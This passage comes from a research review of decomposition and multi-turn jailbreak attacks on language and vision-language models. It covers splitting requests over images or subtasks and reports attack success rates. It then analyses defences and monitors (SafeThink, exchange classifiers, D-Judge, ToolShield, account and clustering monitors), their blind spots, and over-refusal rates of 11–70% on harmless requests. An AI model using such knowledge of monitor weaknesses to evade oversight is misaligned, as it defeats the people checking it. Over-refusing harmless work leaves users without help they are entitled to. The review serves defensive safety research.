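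It is less certain that the harm check caused the improvement. When the researchers left it out of the training examples, harmful answers to single prompts rose from 14.3% to 31.5% in one model and from 4.8% to 15.6% in another. But a simpler dataset, which replaces the reasoning with a flat refusal, did nearly as well as the full method on single prompts, and the Crescendo results don't include that dataset. The harm check has a clearer advantage over flat refusals in preserving other abilities. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score in mathematics and coding fell from 72.6 to 69.5 with the new order and to 55.8 with flat refusals.

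The retraining also made models refuse more harmless requests. The original models refused at most 2% of harmless requests that sounded risky, whereas the retrained versions of the same five models refused between 11.2% and 69.6%. STAR-1, the source of Yong and Bach's 50 examples, had a similar effect when In and colleagues used all 1,000 of its examples. Tripling their own dataset to 3,000 examples reduced refusals of harmless requests to 2.4% in the two models tested, with no increase in harmful answers. However, the 15% result on Crescendo came from training on the smaller dataset. The balance of examples also mattered a great deal, as harmful answers rose back to about 73% with 500 harmless examples instead of 100.

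The content of the retrained models' reasoning mattered more than its length. They used an average of 69 reasoning tokens per query, two to ten times fewer than models trained on the earlier safety datasets.

### Meaning spread over several pictures

An attacker can also divide a request among pictures, which a vision-language model converts into tokens and processes alongside the text. Suppose the pupil sends the tutor photos of a price tag of 1,200, a bank poster advertising 5%, and a calendar with a date three years away circled, and asks, "What would this come to?" Separate text and image filters would detect only a vague question and three everyday objects.

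To answer, the tutor has to identify what each picture shows and guess that the price tag gives the deposit, the poster the interest rate and the calendar the term. The exercise isn't in words until the tutor has done this, and by then it has done much of the work of solving it. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a harmful meaning that arises in the same way: a camera and a bedroom are both ordinary things to photograph, but together they can imply illegal surveillance.

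Filters that check each input separately miss this kind of harm. But the model has all the pictures and text in its context, as it does in other staged reasoning, so separate checking doesn't explain why it would fail to refuse.

One possible explanation is that models have had little practice with harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined. *CSR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety across text and images, started from about 80,000 samples in an existing safety dataset and kept only those in which automatic checks found both the image and the text harmless. This left 40 pairs, or about one in 2,000. A model trained on such data would have seen almost no examples of this kind of harm, so the training gap extends to images.

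Two papers suggest that models can learn to detect harm that arises from a combination of images, or from an image and its caption. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) trained a guard model on sets of harmless images that imply something harmful in combination. The model classified 91.11% of test cases correctly, with balanced results on safe and unsafe sets. Part of the data was generated under controlled conditions, so real social media posts may be harder to classify. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) rewarded a model for finding the relevant evidence in both a picture and its caption and connecting the two, as well as for reaching the right verdict. The gains were modest, with results improving in 81% of the tests on unfamiliar data, by an average of 2.5 points on a standard accuracy measure.

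### Visual reasoning and vulnerability

If a model has to reconstruct the request before it can answer, better visual reasoning could make it more dangerous. *VisCRA* tested this by comparing four reasoning models with the models they were built from. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests paired with harmful images.

| Original model | Success rate | Version with reasoning training | Success rate |
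|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.3 | R1-Onevision | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.3 | MM-Eureka-Qwen | 32.2 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26.3 | MM-Eureka-InternVL | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 3.2 | LLaVA-CoT | 25.3 |

The rate rose in every pair, and *VisCRA* concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off between visual reasoning and safety. The second row makes this hard to accept as a general rule. R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka-Qwen both started from Qwen2.5-VL and learned to reason over images, yet one became far more vulnerable and the other hardly changed. Differences in their training must account for most of that gap. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, answered only 0.4% of the same requests, the lowest rate of the eleven models tested.

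HADES also doesn't test dispersed meaning, because its images are openly harmful. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does, MIR-SafetyBench. Each of its 2,676 items has two to four images, and the harm emerges only from the relation between the images and the instruction. The items cover nine kinds of relation, such as two moments in a sequence of events or a cause and its effect.

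For each item, a language model rewrote a harmful question as a neutral prompt with descriptions of several pictures. An image generator then produced the pictures, each with a written keyword added. The researchers tried the item on a small vision-language model. If the answer wasn't harmful, or the prompt wasn't neutral enough, the item went back for revision, for up to five rounds.

Most of the 19 models tested did badly. Attack success rates ranged from 15.25% for GPT-5.1 to 87.63% for the open reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-lowest rate, 39.20%. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model designed for single images, had a rate of 46.49%, so it appeared safer than most of the newer open models.

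LLaVA-1.5's safe responses made it look safer than it was. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the safe responses by type, and only 1.82% of LLaVA-1.5's were refusals that correctly named the harm. In another 46.51%, LLaVA-1.5 had misunderstood the request, and nearly all the rest were evasive. For GPT-5.1, 87.13% were correct refusals. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.1 recognised and refused about 74% of the items, and LLaVA-1.5 about 1%.

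Fewer misunderstandings could also explain much of the apparent harm from reasoning training. Attacks succeeded 78.21% of the time against Kimi-VL's reasoning version and 74.74% of the time against the ordinary version, a difference of 3.5 points. Harmless responses in which the model misunderstood the request fell from about 5.4% of all items to 2.2%. Nearly the whole increase could therefore come from the model understanding more requests, rather than becoming less careful. In the other pair that Chen and colleagues compare, fewer misunderstandings would explain only about 1.5 points of the 3.9-point difference.

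Chen and colleagues suggest that a model near the limit of its abilities focuses so much on solving the task that it neglects safety. As evidence, they measured attention entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its attention on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. In four models, harmful answers to multi-image items had lower entropy on average than safe ones, while single-image items showed no such pattern. This correlation fits their explanation but does not establish it. Many of the safe answers were vague or showed that the model had misunderstood the request, which might also explain their higher entropy.

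One of the nine relations closely resembles step-by-step task induction. It splits an objective into innocent-looking subquestions and has the model answer each and combine the results. Nine of the 13 open models had their highest attack success rate on these items. GPT-5.1's rate was 10.43%, below its overall rate, so a capable model can evidently learn to detect what the pieces add up to when it has them all at once. Vulnerability seems to rise and then fall as reasoning improves, peaking in middling models because they can combine the answers but don't yet detect the harm in the result.

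However, low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark may not hold against new attacks. *MIDAS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that spreads a request over several images and succeeded 81.46% of the time on average against four commercial models.

### Redirecting the reasoning early

If a model reconstructs a harmful request in its chain of thought, a defence can also catch it there. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a defence that uses a separate classifier to score each step of the reasoning as the model writes it. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

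The researchers tested the defence on six open vision-language models trained to reason, using four sets of jailbreaks. On HADES, it reduced R1-Onevision's attack success rate from 69.07% to 5.65%. On another set, it reduced LlamaV-o1's from 63.33% to 5.74%. Success rates still dropped sharply when the defence could intervene only in the first one to three steps, and later interventions added little.

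They also compared it with cutting the reasoning short, the obvious remedy if reasoning itself is the danger.

| Defence | Average attack success (%) | Average accuracy on visual mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.01 | 63.51 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.09 | 54.41 |
| Reasoning shortened | 31.78 | 52.98 |
| SafeThink | 5.30 | 63.46 |

Removing the reasoning made the models less accurate and left most of the attacks working. More ordinary reasoning did not help either. A reminder to "think again" that didn't mention safety left the models' next steps below the safety threshold, and so did picking the safest of up to 20 continuations written without a reminder. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that these models can still produce safe continuations, but that an attack makes them extremely unlikely and a few words about safety make them likely again. This is close to what Yong and Bach found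 when they increased the harmfulness signal, but Ghosal and colleagues used ordinary text.

The figures may overstate how well the defence works. The researchers chose the reminder using 500 samples from the same four sets of jailbreaks, so it may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. Mathematics problems are also a poor test of how often the defence would make a model refuse harmless requests that sound risky. For task induction, it is also unclear whether any step of the reasoning would look harmful in time. With the pupil's three photographs, the first steps would only describe a price tag and a poster. The classifier could react once the model had written down how the photographs were related, which gives it an advantage over a filter on the inputs.

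### Another route or a new weakness

Images could matter only because they offer another way to deliver the same divided request. Or they could expose a separate weakness, if models are worse at recognising harm in pictures than in equivalent text. To tell these apart, we first need to know how an image affects a model when the image carries no part of the request.

Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. The image clearly changed models' willingness to refuse in 17 of 22 settings (each setting is one model with its reasoning mode on or off), making them stricter in ten and looser in seven. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, while a version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. Photographs had much the same effect as the blank image, but filler text of the same length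 mostly had no such effect.

They present this as a refutation of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which tested ten models with eight image conditions and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the earlier study used clearly harmful requests, and half of its models refused more than 90% of them regardless of the image. A shift in the refusal threshold has little effect on requests so far above it, but a large effect on borderline ones. Both studies also found that adding any image made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter. The text probably does dominate when a request is blatantly harmful, but subtasks are designed to look harmless.

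When a harmful request is sent whole rather than split into steps, models do not seem generally easier to jailbreak through images than through text. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the same 272 harmful aims, with the instruction either typed as text or written inside an image. The typed version succeeded 50.70% of the time and the image version 40.59%. Part of the gap arose because models misread the images, but the typed version still succeeded more often when those cases were excluded, by 50.89% to 42.34%. The gap ranged from less than one percentage point to about 50, depending on the model.

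The content of the accompanying image did make a difference. Compared with no image, one suggesting that the user had official authorisation raised the success rate by 13 points, while a blank image raised it by 2. An average like that can hide large shifts in opposite directions, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. But a user can also claim authority in words, and Wang and colleagues found that the wording of the request mattered more than anything in the images, with a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least successful wordings.

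Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of dispersed meaning. For five models, they compared items from MIR-SafetyBench with versions that put the same harmful aim into a single image. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 19.4% of the time with one image and 65.2% with several, and success rates for the other four models rose by 25 to 45 percentage points. The comparison favors the multi-image items, because the researchers revised them until they worked on a test model but did not do the same for the single-image versions. It also has no text-only version, so it can show that spreading the meaning helps an attacker, but not that doing so requires images.

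On this evidence, images seem to be mainly another way to exploit a weakness that text can already exploit. Models have trouble judging a request they must first put together, and their training seldom covers such requests in text or images. The shift in the refusal threshold seems specific to images, but it is unrelated to splitting a task and makes some models safer.

A controlled comparison would need four versions of every harmful aim, with the request either whole or split and delivered either as text or in images. In the split text version, written descriptions would replace the pictures. If *W* and *S* are the success rates for whole and split requests, the quantity of interest is

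(*S*_image − *W*_image) − (*S*_text − *W*_text).

Suppose splitting a task raised the success rate from 20% to 50% in text. If it did the same in images, the difference between the two increases would be zero, and images would be just another route for the attack. If it raised the rate in images from 20% to 70%, the difference would be 20 points, which would mean that models handle something about combining pictures especially badly.

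The text versions should include a blank image, so that the presence of a picture doesn't itself affect the result. The researchers should write all four versions before trying any of them on a model. They should check separately whether each model understood the request, because a model that can't read the pictures would otherwise seem safe. Each harmful aim would also need a harmless twin with the same structure. For example, someone planning their savings could send the same three photographs as the pupil. Refusing both would show only that the model refuses puzzles of this kind, harmful or not.

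## Whether defences that look beyond one request can catch it

Better training and reasoning can only help a model with what is in its context. A separate defence can cover more, because the service can run it on a whole conversation, everything one account has sent, or the traffic of many accounts. A wider view includes more pieces of a split task, but also more legitimate requests that the defence could misjudge.

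### One request

Brown and colleagues tested how well a guard model, Llama Guard 3, can tell harmful subtasks from harmless ones when it classifies each subtask on its own. They split questions into subtasks, using their own question set, which strong models usually refuse, and WMDP, which the same models almost always answer. They counted subtasks from their own set as harmful and those from WMDP as harmless.

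The guard model had an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for probes) of 0.60 on the subtasks. Given 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless subtask, it would rank about 40 the wrong way round, compared with 50 for random guessing. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreak prompts, which contain the whole question.

Brown and colleagues then trained the guard model on a fifth of the prompts from the attacks it would be tested on. Its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreak prompts but only to 0.76 for subtasks. A real service would rarely have examples from the exact program an attacker uses, so even 0.76 is probably optimistic for a guard model of this size.

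The test was demanding because the harmless subtasks also came from questions about hazardous knowledge. A guard model would more easily distinguish harmful subtasks from recipes and holiday plans. But people with honest questions about sensitive subjects are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and the test measures that kind of error fairly directly.

An AUC does not show how many attacks a service would catch at a false-alarm rate it could tolerate. For a rough idea, suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless subtasks follow normal curves of equal width. The share of harmful subtasks caught at a false-alarm rate *F* is then

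*H* = Φ(√2 · *z*(AUC) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* is the function used earlier for refusal rates and Φ reverses it. If the service accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless subtasks, an AUC of 0.60 means catching about 2% of the harmful ones, and an AUC of 0.76 about 9%. Real scores will not follow the curves exactly, but a guard model in this range clearly misses most subtasks unless it also blocks a lot of honest questions.

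### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI has changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the older method taught a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, so two requests for the same information could get opposite treatment because of their wording. The new method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, scores the answer. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, and another, *h*, measures how much it helps the user. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

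*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.09 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allows a model to describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained with the new method gave safer answers to questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. The two models were about equally safe on openly malicious requests.

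This doesn't solve the problem when every answer is harmless. If the pupil asks for 1.1025 times 1.05, the correct product is completely safe and helpful, so it earns the maximum reward, and a refusal would earn less. The safety and helpfulness scores depend only on one prompt and its answer, so the reward doesn't reflect what the user could later assemble. GPT-5's results in the comparison of attacks are consistent with this explanation. It resisted disguised versions of the whole question better than any other model tested, but decomposition still produced correct answers to about half the questions. GPT-5 differs from the other models in many ways, though, so the results don't show that this training was the cause.

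The method may still help with subtasks that are only partly harmless. An answer with less operational detail gives the attacker less to combine, which lowers the leakage per answer that Glukhov and colleagues tried to limit. The attacker might then need to ask more questions, which would give a defence that looks beyond one request more questions to examine.

### One conversation

Anthropic uses guard models called Constitutional Classifiers, trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier did not receive the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that testers got past it by splitting requests into harmless-looking pieces and by getting answers that made sense only alongside the question. They replaced the prompt classifier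 with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer in the context of the full conversation as the model writes it.

To compare the systems, testers looked for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them. Testers found 13 in the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half the rate. At the old rate we would expect only about four in 226,000 queries, so that difference could easily be luck. Two later versions had 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000. The three newer systems together had 8, when the old rate would have given about 19, which makes a real improvement more likely. The questions and the testers' rewards changed between rounds,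 so the comparison is not exact.

The latest version causes honest users little inconvenience on average. A probe on the model's activations checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real misuse, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. The system also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier. However, false alarms are probably spread unevenly among users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

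An exchange classifier should work well against gradual escalation, because that attack usually ends with forbidden text. The tests provide very little evidence about decomposition attacks. Testers succeeded only if the guarded model gave detailed answers to the forbidden questions, which a decomposition attack never requires it to do.

A defence needs more than access to the conversation history. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared defences for GPT-4o against five conversation attacks, using 159 harmful requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Three guard models that judged each turn separately lowered this to between 40.4% and 48.1%, while two detectors that tracked risk over the whole dialogue lowered it only to 50.2% and 54.2%. The guard models perhaps did better because they were better classifiers to begin with.

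#### Misleading the attacker's scoring model

D-Judge, the defence that Gong and colleagues propose, tries to mislead attacks rather than detect them. Many automated attacks use a second model as a judge, which scores the harmfulness of each reply to measure progress. D-Judge rewrites every reply before the user receives it, keeping the meaning but changing the wording so that a judge is likely to overrate its harmfulness. The attack then builds on useless replies or stops because it appears to have succeeded. A separate language model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other, and D-Judge tries up to five times to produce a version that passes.

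D-Judge lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues judged success by the model's original reply, so the misleading wording did not distort their count. Part of this drop came from attacks stopping too early. Against X-Teaming, the attack that held up best, D-Judge lowered the success rate from 73.0% to 17.0%, but only to 30.8% when the researchers removed the effect of early stopping. The defence was also weaker when the attacker used a newer judge, GPT-5.4, lowering X-Teaming's success rate from 65.2% to 34.8%.

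Honest users get the rewritten replies too. The average score on a test of conversation quality fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. This may overstate the damage, because a language model assigns the scores and D-Judge is designed to mislead such models. Scores barely changed on a test of instruction-following that does not depend on a judge's opinion. The rewriter also takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in an ordinary conversation, so a 500-token reply would take about four seconds longer.

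Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks prepared on another model, because those attacks do not depend on feedback from the defended model. It should also do little against decomposition, because the attacker needs the meaning of each answer, which D-Judge is designed to preserve.

#### Teaching an agent about its tools

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li and colleagues propose ToolShield, a defence for agents. Before using a new tool, the agent reads the tool's documentation and writes test cases of possible misuse, including some that take several turns. It runs them in an isolated environment and summarises the results as a list of safety lessons, which stays in its context when it works for real users. ToolShield doesn't require retraining the model or writing rules by hand for each tool.

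ToolShield lowered the attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk's multi-turn tasks by about 30 percentage points on average across six models. The smallest drop was 18.6 points, and the largest was 49.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate fell from about 72% to 22%. On tasks that experienced testers had split by hand, the same model's rate fell from 93% to 18%. ToolShield helped less when its lessons were written from the tools' documentation alone, without trying out the tools. LlamaFirewall, a conventional set of guardrails, lowered the rate by only 3 points.

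ToolShield gave these agents no extra information about the conversation, because the earlier turns were already in their context. A few pages of lessons made them refuse many more harmful sequences, which fits the training-gap explanation.

The lessons seem to affect honest users little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks with or without the lessons, and its success rate fell from 95.3% to 94.1% with them. Given the sample size, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 2%. Most of the tasks were general, so they don't closely test the effect on honest users whose work resembles an attack. Li and colleagues also had a language model write harmless but borderline tasks to test lessons that seemed too strict, and found no false alarms.

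Two other papers report tests of ToolShield. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found almost the same improvement on the same benchmark, with the attack success rate falling from 84% to 55%. The paper's own defence, which monitors the agent's internal activations and intervenes only when they drift towards danger, lowered the rate to 25%, but its usefulness score on legitimate tasks was 85%, compared with ToolShield's 91%. In *STAC* (2025), the attack success rate against ToolShield rose from 68.5% to 78.1% as the attack adapted.

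#### What developers report

System cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of new models, now often include tests of misuse over several turns. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated part of its multi-turn tests to keep up with changing threats, and that the model performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but gave longer and more detailed replies than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

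In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. So performance on single-request tests does not reliably predict performance on multi-turn tests, or the reverse.

Safety instructions in the system prompt (the operator's text at the start of the context) improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. For Opus 5, the improvement covered both single requests and longer conversations. ToolShield also works by adding text to the context. These comparisons with earlier models show whether a developer's models are getting safer or less safe, but not how many attacks still succeed. They also test behaviour within a conversation, so a model could do well on all of them and still answer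 every subtask sent in a separate chat.

### One account

A service that can link requests to an account can combine evidence from separate conversations. Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor to do this. It scores each request with the guard model they had trained on subtasks, and keeps a list of up to 30 of the account's most suspicious requests. A language model then reads the list, most suspicious first, and decides whether the account is being misused. If so, the service refuses further requests from it.

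The simulated users in the monitor's tests had made between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The last column of the table below uses the normal-curve formula above to estimate the share of harmful cases each monitor would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. A case is a single subtask in the first three rows and a user in the last two.

| Model that makes the decision | What it receives | AUC | Estimated share caught at 1% false alarms |
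|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, untrained | One subtask | 0.60 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | One subtask | 0.76 | 9% |
| Llama-3-70B | One subtask | 0.71 | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 | 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 | 21% |

If the harmless-parts explanation is right, extra information should help a defence more than extra intelligence. On single subtasks, Llama-3-70B did worse than the much smaller, specially trained guard model, so size did not make up for the missing information. But adding the list of related requests raised the small model's AUC by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the large one. The monitor apparently needs both the related requests and a model good enough to work out how they fit together. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so a service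 could probably do better today with the same list.

Suppose the pupil asks for the three multiplications on different days, each in a new chat but from the same school account. A monitor like this could compare all three requests, whereas the tutor in each chat had only one. It would still have to distinguish the pupil from classmates who asked for the same multiplications as practice.

The monitor adds relatively little overhead, since it stores only a short list for each user and needs one extra call to a model. But a false alarm harms an honest user more than one from an ordinary guard model, because it affects the whole account instead of a single question. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker who distracts the monitor can raise its false-alarm rate considerably, whichever classifier it uses. The approach also depends on linking requests to the same user, so it fails if the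 attacker can keep opening new accounts.

### Many accounts

Several of the same researchers then built a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks on agents in which each account receives a narrow task that looks like ordinary engineering. In one test, a standard monitor that judged one context at a time caught nearly every attack kept within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

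Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores the request for suspicion on its own.
2. Another model converts the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which hold earlier requests from all accounts. It adds the request to the closest clusters, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
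4. If the request looks very suspicious, or if a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the new request.

The third step reduces computation. With a million earlier conversations in 5,000 clusters, the monitor needs 5,000 comparisons for a new request instead of a million. The fourth step is slow but rarely runs, so about 99% of the simulated traffic had almost no extra delay.

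The monitor connects requests by their content, so it can link two accounts without evidence that they belong to the same person. In the school example, it might put the three classmates' questions in one cluster because they all involve repeated multiplication by 1.05. Questions from the thirty pupils practising compound interest would fall in the same cluster, and the language model would have to tell the two groups apart.

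In the clustering study, the researchers hid 50 distributed attacks in simulated traffic from coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table gives percentages for roughly comparable settings of the two monitors.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
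|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | One context at a time | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |

The clustering monitor did better than the standard monitor at both traffic levels. At a stricter setting, it caught 85.0% of attacks in the heavier traffic but refused at least one request in 4.30% of harmless conversations. To catch as many attacks, the standard monitor had to do so in 9.01%. One refused request may not end an attack, so the share of attacks caught is higher than the share prevented.

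The researchers report that clustering caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, the 99th-percentile detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. They gave each missed attack a detection time equal to its full length, so some of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. Twenty-five steps is still a long time for an attack to run, although that figure describes nearly the slowest cases.

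Their rules for what counted as misuse limit what the test can show about honest users. They treated practice exercises in computer security as forbidden and ordinary programming as harmless, so that the attacks would be realistic but do no damage. Security professionals do much of the same work for legitimate reasons, and could be wrongly flagged far more often than the programmers in the simulated traffic.

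Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it in 2,985 sessions over two months. They found one weakness that delayed detection and another that raised false alarms, and the researchers changed the design to reduce both. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to try similar versions of an attack from several accounts. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who adapts with enough effort can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

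### When attackers are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if very few users are attackers. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its monitor flags 80% of attackers and 1% of honest users. It would flag 80 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so only about one flag in 126 would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of users who are attackers, *H* the share of attackers flagged and *F* the share of honest users flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

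*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 attackers would add only 20 correct flags. With detection still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%, or one honest user in 12,500, for half the flags to be right.

The monitor in this example is also better than some of those above. Under the normal-curve assumption, catching 80% of attackers with 1% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.99, while the best account monitor reached 0.86. At that AUC, it would catch 21% of attackers, giving 21 correct flags alongside the same 9,999 false alarms. The clustering monitor's results are closer to the example, but it was tested with at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the example has about 10,000 honest users for each attacker. The clustering monitor's advantage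 narrowed as the number of harmless conversations per harmful one rose from 10 to 100.

A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the service re-examines all 10,079 flagged users with a method that still flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest users, 72 correct flags and about 100 false ones remain. The systems by Cunningham and colleagues and by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues both start with checks that need little compute and run a more demanding one only on suspicious cases. With split tasks, however, the two checks may well make the same mistakes. Both would flag an honest biologist whose questions match an attacker's.

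False-alarm rates per query and per user are also easy to confuse. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a share of queries. If each of an honest user's queries had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, someone who sent 100 would have nearly a 5% chance of at least one flag. In practice, flags probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as scientists in sensitive fields, so fewer users would be affected, but some of them much more often.

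What happens after a request is flagged matters as much as how often requests are flagged. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed suspicious questions to a less capable model instead of suspending the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months after the release, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, stayed blocked. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had been on work the company was willing to allow.

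Another way to reduce false alarms is to identify honest specialists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model, one available to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and one for organisations that pass a verification programme in either field. If verified specialists move to the second version, fewer honest users of the first will ask questions that resemble an attacker's, so the service can make its safeguards stricter. But small laboratories and independent researchers who cannot get verified would face those stricter safeguards too.

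## What no defence can tell when requests cannot be linked

Monitors catch split tasks by linking requests that come from the same account or have similar content. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* calculates how well the best possible monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts the service cannot connect. Its defender has unlimited memory and computing power but still doesn't know who ends up with the answers. In Glukhov and colleagues' leakage theory, by contrast, the defence could not rely on remembering earlier questions.

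### Operations, groups and coalitions

An *operation* is one piece of work that a task needs, such as multiplying 1.1025 by 1.05. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, payment details, timing or similar evidence. An *access coalition* is one or more people who pool all their answers. An attack succeeds when one coalition has received answers covering every operation the task needs.

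The service can observe groups but not coalitions, and the two may differ. If three classmates use separate accounts and give their answers to one friend, they form three groups but one coalition. Two sisters who share an account but do their own homework form one group and two coalitions. A monitor with a separate record for each account would miss the classmates' cheating, while one with a single record for all users could flag strangers as accomplices.

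### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose three accounts each ask the tutor for one of the three multiplications. In one case, the pupils pass the answers to a friend, who hands in the graded exercise. In the other, each pupil is checking one line of a practice sheet and keeps the answer. The requests have the same wording, accounts, order and times in both cases.

When the first request arrives, the tutor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision whatever rule it follows. The history is therefore the same when the second request arrives, so the second decision is also the same, and likewise the third. If the rule involves chance, we can suppose that the random choices come out the same way in both worlds. A rule that answers all three requests therefore helps three honest pupils in one world and a cheat in the other, while a rule that refuses one of them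 stops the cheat but also turns away an honest pupil.

Let *O* be everything the service observes, and let *Y* be 1 if one coalition completes the task and 0 if none does. Suppose no group can complete the task alone and no other traffic supplies the missing operations. *O* can then have the same probability distribution whether or not the groups pool their answers. But if the rule sometimes lets every piece through, the distribution of *Y* depends on whether they pool them. So nobody can calculate the attack success rate from *O* alone, however much traffic they collect.

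More analysis of the same requests doesn't help, as with probes on an isolated subtask. A further proof shows that this also holds for anything the service computes from those requests, including summaries and draft answers. The proof doesn't cover evidence from elsewhere, such as an identity check or a record of what someone did with an answer.

The argument rules out certainty, but one world could still be much more likely than the other. If honest pupils hardly ever sent three requests that fitted together neatly, the tutor could reasonably guess that someone was cheating. The reliability of that guess depends on what honest users ask for and how their requests are grouped.

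### A single attempt

The next result concerns an attacker who fixes every request in advance and never retries. Honest users ask for some of the same operations, and the service cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from theirs. Among requests for the same operation, each is therefore equally likely to be the attacker's.

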